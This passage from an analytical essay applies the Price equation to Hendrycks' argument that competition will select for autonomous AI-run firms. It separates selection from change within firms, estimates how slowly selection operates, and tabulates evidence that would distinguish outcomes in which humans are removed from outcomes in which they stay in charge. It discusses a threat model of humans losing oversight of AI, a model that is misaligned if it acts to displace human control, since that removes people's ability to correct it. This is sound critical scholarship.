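Even if every firm became more autonomous next year, it would not follow that selection favored autonomy. They might all be copying a fashion. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to support the argument about natural selection, separates the two. Let z be the share of a firm's work that is autonomous, and let w be the firm's size after a year divided by its size before, which is zero if the firm fails. If all firms start at the same size, the change in the industry's average is

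Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄,

where a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which is positive if more autonomous firms grow faster. The second is change within firms.

Suppose half the firms in an industry do 20% of their work autonomously and the other half do 40%. Over a year, the more autonomous half grows by 10%, the other half doesn't grow, and every firm automates another 10% of its work. The industry's average rises from 30% to about 40.5%, but selection accounts for only about half a percentage point of the increase. Klarna's chatbot, the Commonwealth Bank's reversal and the surveys all concern change within firms, so they don't measure selection. To measure it, researchers would have to follow many firms for years and record how autonomous each one was, how fast it grew and whether it survived.

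Selection through failure alone is also slow. Suppose that 1% of an industry's firms are autonomous, that 8% of them fail each year compared with 12% of the others, and that no new firms enter. The autonomous share would rise to only about 1.14% after three years and would take about a century to reach half. If the surviving autonomous firms also grew 30% faster each year than the others, they would account for half of the industry's output after about 15 years. AI agents capable of running a business have existed for perhaps two years, so even strong selection would hardly be visible yet.

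Investors can delay selection further. The businesses in the AI trials did not have to earn enough to pay for their AI models, and Klarna is still making a net loss. An unprofitable firm can survive for years if investors believe in its future, so its survival reflects their expectations more than the quality of its service.

### Evidence that would favor each prediction

| Prediction | Failures and lost clients | Prices | Insurance premiums |
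|---|---|---|---|
| Competition removes people | Firms with human review lose clients even in high-stakes work | Clients pay nothing extra for human review | Firms that remove reviewers pay no more than before |
| Reliability keeps people in charge | Autonomous firms lose clients after severe errors, even when they are cheaper | Clients pay more for a firm with people in control | Autonomous firms pay much more or cannot get cover |
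| Mixed forms win | Autonomous firms do well in checkable, low-stakes work and badly elsewhere | Clients pay more for human review only when a mistake would be expensive | Cover is cheap for agents in narrow roles and rare for general-purpose agents |

Cost alone could also produce any of these patterns. If autonomous firms win because they charge half as much, their success is not evidence about whether clients value reliability. A fairer test would compare firms that have the same prices and the same average losses from errors but differ in how much those losses vary. If the steadier firms kept their clients longer, that would support Hannan and Freeman's premise, and cost could not explain the result. Insurers may be able to run a version of this test first, by checking whether firms with the same expected losses pay different premiums because their worst losses differ.
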